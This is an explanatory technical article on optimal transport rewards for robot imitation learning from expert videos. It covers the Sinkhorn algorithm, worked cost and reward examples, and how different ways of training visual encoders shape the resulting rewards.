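# Optimal transport rewards over learned visual embeddings for robot imitation

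## Learning a robot task from an expert video

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a robot learns a task from an expert's demonstrations instead of being programmed for it. The expert may be a person or another robot, and the demonstration may be just a video. One way to learn from a video is to film the robot's own attempts, compare them with the expert's video, and reward the robot when the two match. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one collection of things onto another over the least total distance, can make this comparison. It compares short lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the images. The robot then uses the reward to improve by trial and error.

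### Policy and reward

In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) simulate a robot arm at a table with two objects and a marked goal region. The arm has to push the objects into the region, and its user wants them pushed together rather than one at a time. Eighteen numbers describe the scene at any moment: ten for the arm, six for the objects' positions, and two for their distances from the goal.

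A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. A reward is a number that scores each moment of an attempt. For this task Tian and colleagues use

$$r = -\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the objects' distances from the goal and $p_1$ and $p_2$ their positions. The first term penalises the distance of whichever object is farther from the goal, and the second penalises the gap between them. Say both objects start 40 cm from the goal and 5 cm apart. The reward, in metres, is −0.45. If the arm pushes both halfway, it rises to −0.25. If instead the arm takes one object all the way and leaves the other where it was, the farther object is still 40 cm out and the gap has grown to about 40 cm, so the reward falls to about −0.80. That is worse than doing nothing.

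In reinforcement learning, a robot uses a reward to learn a policy by trial and error. The robot makes an attempt, called a rollout, collects a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. It tries to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

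All of this assumes that we already have the formula. A simulator provides $d_1$ and $d_2$ directly, but with a real table and a camera, someone would have to build software to find the objects in the images. Someone would also have to think of the second term. Tian and colleagues give the example of a kitchen counter where the owner wants plates stacked by colour, cups moved one at a time, food scraps swept up in groups and the espresso machine left alone. It is much easier to demonstrate these preferences than to write them as a formula.

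### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to use a demonstration, and it involves no reward or trial and error. The expert steers the robot while a computer records the robot's observations and the expert's actions. Supervised learning then fits a policy to those pairs, typically by minimising the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's.

Errors can compound when the cloned policy runs by itself. Suppose its first push lands a centimetre to the left of the expert's, and the object turns slightly. No demonstration contains an object turned that way, so the policy has to extrapolate, and its next error is likely to be larger. In *Watch and Match*, Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a navigation problem in which an agent must get round an obstacle to the opposite corner. A policy cloned from a single demonstration stays close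 to the expert's path but still fails. One known remedy is to have the expert label the correct action in the states the learner reaches, but as Papagiannis and Li (2020) point out in *Imitation Learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, the expert then has to be available throughout.

Behavior cloning won't work from video alone because the frames show objects moving but don't record motor commands. If the demonstrator is a human hand, no commands exist that a robot arm could reuse. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto et al., 2023) lists two situations where this matters, when a robot is too hard to steer smoothly by remote control and when the demonstrator's possible actions differ from the imitator's. Some methods train a model to guess the missing actions. The alternative is to find the actions through reinforcement learning and use the video only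 as a source of reward. This requires more exploration because the policy starts out random and can't be initialized from the expert's actions.

### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert acted well under some unspecified reward, and tries to infer that reward from the expert's behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's.

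Tian and colleagues trace the classic way round this to work by Abbeel and Ng in 2004 and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, which has the learner match the expert's features. Assume the unknown reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = w \cdot \varphi$, where $\varphi$ might list the objects' distances from the goal and the gap between them. Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's average features and $\mu_\pi$ for the learner's. The difference in their average reward is then

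$$w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_\pi)$$

If the averages agree, this is zero for every possible $w$, so the learner does as well as the expert even if the weights are unknown. This holds only if the list contains everything the real reward depends on. If it omits the gap, matching the averages does not directly penalise an arm that pushes the objects one at a time.

For years people wrote these lists by hand. Adversarial imitation replaced them with a second neural network, the discriminator. In the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016), the discriminator receives a state and an action and outputs the probability that they came from the learner rather than the expert. The policy earns reward where that probability is low. Training alternates between updating the discriminator on new rollouts and updating the policy with the new discriminator.

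This is why the reward keeps shifting. The same push in the same situation may score well after one round and badly after the next, because the discriminator has since picked up on some other difference between learner and expert. Haldar and colleagues list this instability first among the reasons inverse reinforcement learning needs so much practice time. Early in training, the learner also visits states that the expert never visited, so the discriminator separates the two perfectly. Its output can then saturate and give the policy almost nothing to improve on, as Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*. If imitation succeeds, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, conclude that the discriminator is not a proper reward function, since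 a constant 0.5 could not teach the task to another robot.

Optimal transport addresses the early problem. Zhu and colleagues give the simplest case, in which the learner is always at point x and the expert always at point y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, is infinite here whether the points are a millimetre or a kilometre apart. The transport cost is the distance from x to y, so it falls as the learner gets closer. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case using the traditional analogy of moving earth. Each moment of the learner's rollout is a pile of dirt, each moment of the demonstration is a hole, and a transport plan specifies how much of each pile goes into each hole. The transport reward for a moment is essentially minus the cost of moving its pile.

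### First with states, then with images

The early transport methods worked on low-dimensional states, which are lists of quantities such as joint angles and velocities that a simulator reports exactly. Xiao and colleagues connected optimal transport to inverse reinforcement learning in 2019. They considered rewards that differ between any two situations by no more than the distance between them, and looked for the one that most separates the expert from the learner. The size of that separation is the Wasserstein distance, the standard transport distance between two distributions. In practice they still trained a network to represent the reward while the policy was learning, so the reward was smoother but kept changing during training.

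Dadashi and colleagues compute the reward directly from the demonstrations and the rollout so far, without training a reward network. Their method greedily matches each new step of a rollout to the nearest expert steps that still have unmatched weight, which gives an upper bound on the true transport cost. It uses the Euclidean distance between states and actions, with each coordinate scaled by how much it varied in the expert's data. They tested the method on six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, keeping only every twentieth step of most demonstrations. It finished ahead of a strong adversarial method on four tasks, level on one and behind on one, although the adversarial method learned faster on three of them. Most notably, a simulated humanoid learned to run from a single subsampled demonstration.

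The same year, Papagiannis and Li computed a plan for whole rollouts with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative method that gives an approximate, slightly blurred answer. Because the plan depends on everything else in the rollout, the same state and action can receive quite different rewards in different rollouts, a problem that Dadashi and colleagues' reward shares. To address this, Papagiannis and Li measured distance in a feature space and trained the features adversarially to place non-expert behaviour farther from the expert's. This made the reward signal sharper, but it also meant that the reward again changed during training.

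Chang and colleagues later showed that the trained features were unnecessary when learning from states. They applied the Sinkhorn algorithm to pairs of successive states with a fixed distance and reused old rollouts for training. From one demonstration without actions, their better variant reached between 95% and 105% of the expert's score on four locomotion tasks and 74% on the humanoid. A state-only version of Papagiannis and Li's method never got above 17%, but the comparison puts that method at a disadvantage because it stops at one million simulator steps, and Papagiannis and Li had used about 12.5 million on most tasks. Chang and colleagues' results still show that a fixed distance can be enough when the state is a short list of physically meaningful numbers.

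A small colour image, 100 pixels on a side, is a list of 30,000 numbers, and the distance between two such lists has little to do with how far objects have moved on the table. If a dark block on a pale surface slides sideways by its own width, the pixels it leaves turn pale and the pixels it now covers turn dark. If it slides across the whole table, the same number of pixels change by the same amount. Pixel distance therefore ignores how far the block moved, the same flaw that made the Kullback–Leibler divergence useless. Dimming the lamp a little changes every pixel, and may well produce a larger distance than either move. Zhu and colleagues add that estimates of transport distances can converge slowly when each point has very many coordinates, so raw observations are "rarely the right transport space".

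The method therefore uses an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short vector called its embedding. Tian and colleagues' embeddings have 32 numbers. With a good encoder, two images of nearly the same stage of the task get nearby embeddings, even if the lamp has dimmed. Dadashi and colleagues had already tried this in 2020, in a side experiment on opening a door with a simulated hand. They used a distance learned from pixels and no expert actions.

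Image-based methods followed over the next two years. Cohen and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Pixel Observations for Continuous Control*, trained the encoder and the policy together, and Haldar and colleagues later did the same. This brings back the problem of a shifting reward, because any change to the encoder changes the distances used to compute it. Both groups compute the reward from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Across 20 simulated tasks, Haldar and colleagues' method reached 90% of expert performance 7.8 times faster, on average, than the strongest earlier methods.

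That figure also depended on demonstrations that included actions, a policy that started from a cloned one, and a cloning term that kept it from straying. Haldar and colleagues report that adding transport rewards to a cloned policy brought only marginal gains until they included that term. A better test of transport's contribution is their comparison with an adversarial method given the same starting policy and cloning term. That method improved too, but on average it learned less efficiently and less stably than the transport version. In 2023 Tian and colleagues went further and froze the encoder before policy learning began, so encoder updates could no longer cause drift.

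Research on both lines continues, with *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) taking the adversarial approach and *FOCUS* (2026) using transport to supervise imitation from observations. Zhu and colleagues, whose survey mainly covers work up to April 2026, are fairly cautious about the approach. They think transport is worth using when learner and expert barely overlap, as they do early in imitation. For online imitation, they suggest starting with a distance over learned features, as a reasonable first experiment and not an established best choice. They also report a 2026 result by Dong, Omori and Ross in which simpler rewards, based on closeness to the expert's states without an optimal plan, matched transport rewards on broad benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues think that many papers gain as much from the representation as from the transport, and that the controlled experiments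 needed to separate the two are mostly missing.

The reward therefore depends heavily on the encoder. Two images with the same embedding have the same distance to every frame of the expert video, however different the scenes are. If the encoder discards the gap between the two objects, no matching rule can recover the owner's wish to have them pushed together. If it retains the colour of the tablecloth, changing the tablecloth can alter the reward. The tablecloth's colour is an irrelevant feature, meaning one that the embedding encodes although it has no bearing on whether the task is done as wanted. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. In a harder version of Tian and colleagues' pushing task, the shape of the objects matters and their colour is a distraction, while on the kitchen counter the colour of the plates is what matters. The encoder therefore has to keep the features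 that matter for a given task and person, and drop the others.

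## How the reward is computed from two videos

Once the robot finishes a rollout, a program encodes every frame of the rollout and of the expert video, computes the distance between each rollout frame and each expert frame, and finds the way of matching the two videos that gives the smallest total distance. Each rollout frame then gets a reward that depends on how far it is from the expert frames matched to it. This procedure has been fairly stable. Haldar and colleagues used it in 2022 in their image-based method, Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT), and Zhu and colleagues give the same reward formula in their 2026 survey.

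For example, suppose the expert video has three frames and the encoder turns each into an embedding of two numbers. The embeddings are (1, 0) with the gripper at the start, (0.8, 0.6) when it is partway, and (0, 1) at the goal. The robot stalls for one frame and then reaches the goal, so the embeddings of its rollout are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### Frame costs

Real embeddings are longer. The encoder in *Teach a Robot to FISH* (Haldar, Pari and colleagues, 2023) turns an 84 by 84 pixel image into 512 numbers. (The method's name, FISH, stands for Fast Imitation of Skills from Humans.) In ROT, one "frame" can be a stack of consecutive images, so its embedding can reflect movement as well as position.

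Write $z_t$ for the embedding of rollout frame $t$ and $e_j$ for the embedding of expert frame $j$. The frame cost is the distance between them. Both ROT and FISH use the cosine cost, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$C_{tj} = 1 - \frac{z_t \cdot e_j}{\lVert z_t \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. In the example, the full table of costs is:

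| | Expert: start | Expert: partway | Expert: goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout frame 1 (start) | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Rollout frame 2 (start) | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Rollout frame 3 (goal) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Two videos of 125 frames each would give a table of 15,625 costs.

### The transport plan

Each video has a total mass of 1, split equally among its frames. With $T$ frames in the rollout and $M$ in the expert video, each rollout frame has mass $1/T$ and each expert frame receives $1/M$. The transport plan, $P$, is a second table of the same size as the first. Its entry $P_{tj}$ is the mass moved from rollout frame $t$ to expert frame $j$. No entry can be negative, each row must sum to $1/T$, and each column must sum to $1/M$. The videos can have different lengths. If the rollout has five frames and the expert video has four, each row sums to 0.20 and each column to 0.25, so some rollout frames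 must split their mass between expert frames.

Many plans satisfy these rules. The optimal one has the lowest total cost:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j=1}^{M} C_{tj} P_{tj}$$

In the example, each frame has a mass of 1/3. The third rollout frame is identical to the expert's goal frame, so all its mass goes there at zero cost. The first two rollout frames supply the mass for the expert's start and partway frames. Moving mass to the start frame has zero cost, and moving it to the partway frame has a cost of 0.2 per unit, so the total is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. Any other arrangement would send some mass from the start to the goal at the much higher cost of 1 per unit.

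Stalling lowers the reward here only because of the rule about columns, which requires every expert frame to receive equal mass. If each rollout frame could go to its nearest expert frame, all three would find an exact match, and skipping the middle of the task would not lower the reward. Equal mass also means that if an expert's hand rests in one place for half the video, half of the rollout's mass has to go to those frames, so a robot that doesn't pause there gets a lower reward.

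### Reading off the reward

The transport reward for a rollout frame is minus the cost of moving its own mass:

$$r_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} C_{tj} P^*_{tj}$$

These rewards sum over the rollout to minus the total transport cost, so a higher total reward means the two videos are closer together. In the main text of the FISH paper, the formula lacks the minus sign and sums over the whole rollout, but the appendix gives the form above. Without the minus sign, the robot would get more reward for looking less like the expert.

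The example has more than one optimal plan. One matches the first rollout frame to the start and the second to the partway frame, giving rewards of 0, −0.067 and 0. Another swaps these matches, giving −0.067, 0 and 0. In the symmetric plan, each of the two frames sends half its mass to the start and half to the partway frame, and the rewards are −0.033, −0.033 and 0. The total is the same in all three plans, but they divide the penalty for the stall differently between the first two frames.

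Whichever plan the solver picks, the penalty for stalling is small. A robot that never moved would score −0.4, a penalty six times as large. *See to Touch* (Guzey, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, in which the robot repeats the first frame and then stays one frame behind the expert. This delay also incurs only a small penalty, because neighbouring frames of a real video look alike. That seems reasonable if the pace of the task doesn't matter. But the formula doesn't depend on the order of the frames at all, so playing the expert video backwards would incur no penalty.

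### Entropy and the Sinkhorn algorithm

Finding the exact plan is a linear programming problem. For two videos of $N$ frames, standard solvers take time that grows roughly as $N^3 \log N$, and the robot needs a new plan after every rollout. Most methods therefore solve a slightly different problem:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{t,j} C_{tj} P_{tj} - \varepsilon H(P), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{t,j} P_{tj} \log P_{tj}$$

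Here $H$ is the entropy of the plan, which is highest when the mass is spread evenly over the table. The weight $\varepsilon$ controls how evenly the solver spreads the mass. Some papers write the entropy term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the even plan, which differs only by a constant and so gives the same plan.

The new problem has exactly one solution, and it always has a simple form. Define $K_{tj} = e^{-C_{tj}/\varepsilon}$, which is close to 1 for a cheap match and close to 0 for an expensive one. The solution is then

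$$P_{tj} = u_t K_{tj} v_j$$

with one positive number $u_t$ for each row and one positive number $v_j$ for each column. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds these numbers by fixing the rows and the columns in turn. It starts with every $v_j = 1$ and repeats two updates:

$$u_t \leftarrow \frac{1/T}{\sum_j K_{tj} v_j}, \qquad v_j \leftarrow \frac{1/M}{\sum_t K_{tj} u_t}$$

The first update makes every row sum to $1/T$. The second does the same for the columns, which slightly changes the row sums, so the algorithm repeats both updates until the changes are negligible. Each round takes time proportional to $N^2$.

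In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the columns have the correct sums after one round, but the rows sum to 0.307, 0.307 and 0.385 instead of 0.333. After a few more rounds, the plan converges. Its first two rows are each (0.158, 0.132, 0.043), and its third is (0.017, 0.069, 0.247). The rewards are now −0.069, −0.069 and −0.044. The third rollout frame perfectly matches the expert's goal frame, but its reward is still negative because the blur moves about a quarter of its mass to other expert frames.

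A larger entropy weight spreads the transport plan more evenly across frame pairs and can change which behaviour scores best. The table below gives the total reward for three rollouts: an exact copy of the expert, the rollout that stalls and then reaches the goal, and one that stays in the partway position for all three frames.

| Rollout | Exact plan | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | Completely even plan |
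|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | −0.020 | −0.165 | −0.246 | −0.356 |
| Stalls, then reaches goal | −0.067 | −0.068 | −0.183 | −0.280 | −0.422 |
| Stays partway | −0.200 | −0.200 | −0.200 | −0.200 | −0.200 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the robot earns a higher reward by going partway through the task and staying there than by copying the expert perfectly. Each robot frame is matched almost evenly to all the expert frames, so the reward is close to minus the average distance to them, and that average is small for a position in the middle of the task.

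If the weight $\varepsilon$ is very small, the entries of $K$ become tiny, the algorithm needs many more rounds, and the numbers can become too small for the computer to represent. Working with logarithms avoids this last problem. Zhu and colleagues advise choosing $\varepsilon$ on the same scale as typical costs. In the example, the average cost between the expert's own frames is about 0.36, and the table suggests using an $\varepsilon$ well below that.

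In 2023, Chang and colleagues tested the weight on five simulated locomotion tasks, using states rather than images. Changing it from their default of 0.05 to 0.005 or 0.1 lowered final scores by less than 10% on every task, but raising it to 0.5 lowered them by between 11% and 59%. They conclude that the weight can usually stay at a small default value. Their default won't carry over to images, because their distances are in different units from cosine costs.

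They also tried a network simplex solver, which is supposed to find the exact plan, and the scores fell by between 1% and 34%. This drop is weak evidence that a little blur helps, because one of the solvers had probably stopped early. At very low weights, their Sinkhorn plans had lower transport costs than the simplex plans, which is impossible if both solvers have finished and both plans satisfy the mass constraints.

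The first row of the table also shows that adding entropy means a perfect copy no longer scores zero. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half the regularised cost of transporting each video onto itself. Zhu and colleagues point out that without this correction, the transport term keeps pushing the policy to change even when it already matches the expert. They add that many methods omit the correction anyway.

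### Choosing the distance and the scale

Cosine cost ignores the length of a vector, so it treats (1, 0) and (3, 0) as identical, while Euclidean distance treats them as different. The better choice depends on whether length carries information, as it often does in a list of joint angles and speeds. When Chang and colleagues replaced their default distance, the square root of the Euclidean distance, with cosine cost, the humanoid's score fell by 35%. With plain Euclidean distance it fell by 23%, and Euclidean distance beat cosine on four of the five tasks. The case for cosine is stronger with learned embeddings, because an encoder's overall output scale is often arbitrary and cosine cost always stays between 0 and 2. The experiment used states, so it can't show which distance works better for embeddings.

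The choice matters less if the program first rescales every embedding to length one. Then

$$\lVert z_t - e_j \rVert^2 = 2 C_{tj}$$

so squared Euclidean distance gives the same plan as cosine cost, with rewards twice as large (and the entropy weight doubled to match). Unsquared distance still behaves differently. For small angles, cosine cost grows with the square of the angle: 60 degrees costs 0.5, but 6 degrees costs only about 0.005. Near misses are therefore very cheap. In the example, stalling costs a sixth as much as never moving under cosine cost, and nearly a third as much under Euclidean distance. For a task like putting a key in a lock, where the last small movement is the whole point, this could be a real drawback.

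Cosine cost also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The cost from the start frame to the goal frame is 1, but the costs from the start to the partway frame and from there to the goal add up to only 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Strictly speaking, the total transport cost is therefore not a Wasserstein distance, although papers often call it one.

Rewards also need scaling because each frame has mass $1/T$, so its reward shrinks as the rollout gets longer. In a rollout of 125 frames, the worst possible reward for one frame under cosine cost is −2/125, or −0.016. Both ROT and FISH multiply the rewards by 10. In principle, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change the size of the learning updates. In ROT, doubling the reward without changing the cloning term also weakens the policy's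 incentive to stay close to the demonstration.

### Choosing what to match

With several demonstrations, the program has to choose which one to compare with the rollout. Tian and colleagues use ten expert videos and choose the closest, a rule that they credit to ROT. For each video $k$ they find the best plan and its total cost, and then keep the video with the lowest total:

$$k^* = \arg\min_{k} \; \min_{P} \sum_{t,j} C^{(k)}_{tj} P_{tj}$$

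This means solving ten transport problems per rollout, but it lets the robot commit to one expert's route. Suppose one expert reaches round an obstacle from the left and another from the right. If the program pooled their frames into one demonstration, half of the mass would have to go to each side, and a robot that took either route properly would be penalized for not taking the other. But the closest video can change between rollouts, and the same frame can then get a different reward. The question of how to handle several demonstrations hardly comes up in FISH, where the robot has between one and three for each task.

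A program can also leave out most of the frames. Guzey and colleagues taught a four-fingered robot hand from a single demonstration, and compared only the last ten frames of the rollout with the last frame of the expert video. With one expert frame there is only one possible plan, since all the mass has to go there. Each of the ten frames gets

$$r_t = -\frac{C_{t1}}{10}$$

where expert frame 1 is now the final image. What remains is simply the average distance to a picture of the goal. On six tasks the hand succeeded in 44 of 60 trials with this reward and in 18 of 60 when the program matched all the frames. Guzey and colleagues blame matches between frames from different stages of the task, such as the robot's early frames and the expert's late ones. Their result is a warning against assuming that more matching is better, although a goal picture can't convey any preference about how the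 robot gets there.

### Waiting for the rollout to end

The program can't compute a frame's final reward until the rollout ends, because the plan depends on every frame. In the example, the first frame exactly matches the expert's first frame, but it still gets −0.033 in the symmetric plan because the robot stalled afterwards. If the second frame had shown the partway position, the first would have scored 0.

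ROT and FISH therefore keep the frames and actions of a rollout in a temporary list. When the rollout ends, the program computes the plan, attaches a reward to every step, and moves the list into a larger store called a replay buffer. The learner can keep training on earlier rollouts while the current one is in progress.

### Keeping the encoder still

A change in the encoder can shift the reward even when both videos stay the same. In the example, suppose a training update moves the embedding of the partway frame from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8). The cost from the start to that frame rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the penalty for stalling doubles from 0.067 to 0.133.

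The ROT paper describes its slowly updated copy of the encoder in two ways. The main text mentions Polyak averaging, which moves the copy a small step towards the current encoder at each update:

$$\phi' \leftarrow \tau \phi + (1 - \tau)\phi'$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the current encoder, $\phi'$ for those of the copy, and $\tau$ is a small number such as 0.01. The appendix says instead that the program copies the weights across every 20,000 steps. Averaging makes the reward drift smoothly, while periodic copying holds it fixed and then changes it all at once. The difference matters for the physical experiments, where an hour of training came to only about 6,000 steps. If the program used the 20,000-step schedule there too, it never updated the copy, and the reward encoder was in effect frozen.

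FISH trains its encoder by behaviour cloning on the demonstrations, then freezes it while the robot practises. Haldar and colleagues compared this with an encoder that kept changing during practice, on two physical tasks with ten trials each. The robot flipped a bagel nine times with each encoder, but it picked up a dollar bill eight times with the frozen encoder and never with the changing one. This supports freezing, but it doesn't prove that the changing reward caused the failures, because the policy in FISH also takes the embeddings as input. A changing encoder therefore disturbs both the policy's observations and its reward.

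In their simulated experiments, Tian and colleagues avoid that confusion by giving the policy the objects' true positions instead of embeddings, so their frozen encoder affects only the reward.

A frozen encoder doesn't improve as the robot practices. A minute of good demonstrations includes few images of dropped or toppled objects, but practice will produce many. If an encoder trained on those demonstrations gives a toppled object nearly the same embedding as an upright one, further practice won't correct the mistake.

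### Learning from stored rewards

Once the rewards are in the replay buffer, ROT and FISH treat them like any other reward. Both use an off-policy learner, which can learn from rollouts made by earlier versions of the policy. This makes better use of each rollout, which is important when collecting them takes time on a real robot.

The learner, a version of an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient, trains two kinds of network. A critic estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. To train the critic, the program draws random steps from the buffer and computes a target for each:

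$$y_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \min_{k=1,2} Q_k(s_{t+3}, a_{t+3})$$

The first three terms are stored transport rewards. The last term estimates the rewards after them, using the action the current policy chooses. The program takes the lower of two critics' estimates because a single critic tends to overestimate. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

However, the stored rewards go out of date, because each was computed from the transport plan for one rollout, and the current policy would produce a different rollout with a different plan. The critic also doesn't receive the whole rollout as input, so when similar situations have different rewards, it can only learn something like their average. If the encoder changes during training, the buffer may also mix rewards from several versions of it.

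Chang and colleagues offer a partial defence of old rewards. If the policy has improved since an earlier rollout, that rollout was at least as far from the expert as the current one, so its transport cost is an upper bound on the current cost:

$$W(\text{current rollout}, \text{expert}) \le W(\text{earlier rollout}, \text{expert})$$

where $W$ is the total transport cost. Bringing down the upper bound should then help to bring down the real cost. The argument depends on the policy getting steadily better, and policies don't always do that. Haldar and colleagues describe in the ROT paper how a cloned policy can get worse at the start of practice, because it follows a critic that hasn't learned anything yet. The bound also applies to the total for a rollout, while the critic learns from the reward of each frame. The stronger support is practical: Chang and colleagues' locomotion scores came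 from reusing old rollouts in this way.

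## What each way of training an encoder makes it keep

A transport reward uses the distances between embeddings as they are, so a dimension that varies a lot from frame to frame contributes a lot to the frame costs, even if it has nothing to do with the task. A policy that takes embeddings as input can learn to ignore irrelevant dimensions.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control*, compared 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated tasks. R3M ranked first when they trained policies by behaviour cloning, but second to last when they used ROT's transport reward. The policy took R3M's embeddings as input both times, so the reward is the more likely cause of the drop. An encoder can keep all the information a task needs and still give poor rewards if that information accounts for too little of the distance between embeddings.

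Training determines which features an encoder keeps and how much each one contributes to the distance between embeddings. It adjusts the network's weights to lower a score called the loss, so the encoder tends to keep features that help lower it. The encoder may lose other features, but training doesn't force it to drop them, so it is easier to predict what an encoder will keep than what it will drop.

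### Photographs, patches and crops

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people labelled with the kind of thing each one shows. In the usual version, a network outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories, and training minimises

$$L = -\log p_{\text{correct}}$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability that the network gives to the right category. The programmer then removes the layer that outputs the probabilities and uses the vector below it as the embedding.

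In ImageNet classification, a mug has the same label wherever it is in the picture, so this loss favours features that indicate the mug's presence and does little to make the network record its position. But when a robot pushes two objects across a table, only their positions change. We expect an ImageNet encoder to give small transport costs between the start and end of such a task, and perhaps larger ones if someone left a new object at the edge of the table.

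Masked visual pre-training (MVP) needs no labels. The program cuts each image into patches, hides most of them, and trains a network to fill in the missing pixels:

$$L = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true pixels of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the network's prediction. The loss weights every hidden patch equally. An image 224 pixels on a side contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a block that covers two patches accounts for about 1% of the loss on average. The table, the wall and the robot's arm make up most of the rest. The embedding should therefore hold a lot of detail about background, texture and lighting. Tian and colleagues suspect that this is why MVP did badly in their transport experiments.

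Hu and colleagues tested a masked autoencoder, the kind of network behind MVP, and its transport rewards led to almost no success on any set of tasks. When they matched two expert videos of the same task, nearly every frame of one was about equally similar to every frame of the other. They suggest that all the embeddings point in almost the same direction.

This can distort the reward even if the remaining differences are the right ones. For example, if the start, partway and goal frames have embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), adding a third coordinate of 10 to each makes every cosine cost 101 times smaller, so the cost from start to goal falls from 1 to about 0.01. The exact transport plan doesn't change, because all the costs shrink by the same factor. But the Sinkhorn algorithm with an entropy weight of 0.1 now produces an almost even plan, and a robot that stays partway gets a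 higher reward than one that copies the expert perfectly. A much smaller entropy weight would fix this example, but it wouldn't help if most of the remaining difference came from the background.

The encoders that did well in the study all use joint embedding, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to two random crops of the same photograph, often with altered colours. To stop the network from giving every image the same embedding, some methods also train it to give different photographs dissimilar embeddings. Another method, DINO, trains the network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself.

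The training of these encoders does little more than ImageNet classification to encourage recording exact positions, so the prediction above does not easily explain their success. Among the ImageNet-trained encoders, the best predictor of transport performance was how often an image's nearest neighbours in embedding space belonged to the same ImageNet category, with a correlation of 0.91. That test relies on raw distances, as the transport reward does. By this measure an ordinary ImageNet classifier should give good rewards, but the 14 encoders did not include one. Tian and colleagues tested one, and their simulated arm succeeded at most about 10% of the time. The difference may be due to the tasks, since theirs required the robot to keep two objects together, while many of Hu and colleagues' tasks, such as opening a microwave, mainly require reaching an end state.

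### Order in time

R3M learns from Ego4D, about 3,000 hours of first-person video of everyday activity. Its loss has three parts. A time-contrastive term pulls a frame's embedding closer to those of frames near it in time than to those of later frames or frames from other videos. A language term ties the video to a written description of what the person is doing, and a sparsity penalty pushes most of the embedding's numbers towards zero.

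The time-contrastive term favours whatever changes steadily during a video. That can be a hand approaching a cup, but it can also be the view shifting as the head turns, because the camera is worn on someone's head. The wallpaper may be enough to tell two videos apart. The language term favours what people mention in descriptions, and few would mention the gap between two objects. R3M might still track progress fairly well. In Hu and colleagues' examples, its rewards followed the true rewards more closely than the masked autoencoder's did, but less closely than those of MoCo v2, a joint-embedding encoder.

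Temporal cycle consistency targets progress more directly. It uses several videos of the same task. Pick a frame in one video, find the most similar frame in another, and then find the frame in the first video that is most similar to that one. This round trip should end where it began. Picking a single nearest frame gives no usable gradient for training, so the method uses a weighted average instead. For a frame with embedding $u_i$ and a second video with embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_M$,

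$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert u_i - v_k \rVert^2}}{\sum_{l} e^{-\lVert u_i - v_l \rVert^2}}, \qquad \tilde{v} = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

The program then compares $\tilde{v}$ with the frames of the first video in the same way, and the loss penalises a match far from frame $i$.

The features that help with this round trip change as the task advances and look alike across videos at the same stage. The colour of the tablecloth doesn't help if it stays the same within each video but varies between videos. Keeping only the helpful features is close to ideal if all that matters is reaching the goal. Tian and colleagues explain what goes wrong when the user also wants two objects to move together. Pushing just one object to the goal makes the scene look more like the finished task, so the robot still gets a higher reward. If the objects stay together in all of the training videos, the gap between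 them hardly changes, so it can't help to identify the stage and training doesn't make the encoder keep it.

### The expert's actions

Behaviour cloning can also train an encoder. Put a small network $\pi$ on top of the encoder $f$, and train both to reproduce the expert's action $a_t$ from the image $o_t$:

$$L = \sum_t \lVert a_t - \pi(f(o_t)) \rVert^2$$

Then $\pi$ is discarded and $f$ is kept. Two frames need different embeddings if the expert acted differently in them, and can share one if the expert did the same thing. This often separates relevant details, such as a keyhole that affects how the expert moves, from irrelevant ones, such as a poster on the wall.

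But the same action can belong to different stages. If the expert moves left to fetch a plate at the start and left again to fetch a cup at the end, the loss does little to separate those frames, and the transport plan may match one to the other. In a small dataset, such as FISH's one to three demonstrations, the object may also always be in the same place. The gripper's position may then be enough to predict every action, and the encoder could discard information about the object.

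Like any behaviour cloning, this needs the expert's actions. Tian and colleagues say it is unclear whether a reward that depends on one robot's action labels would work for a different body.

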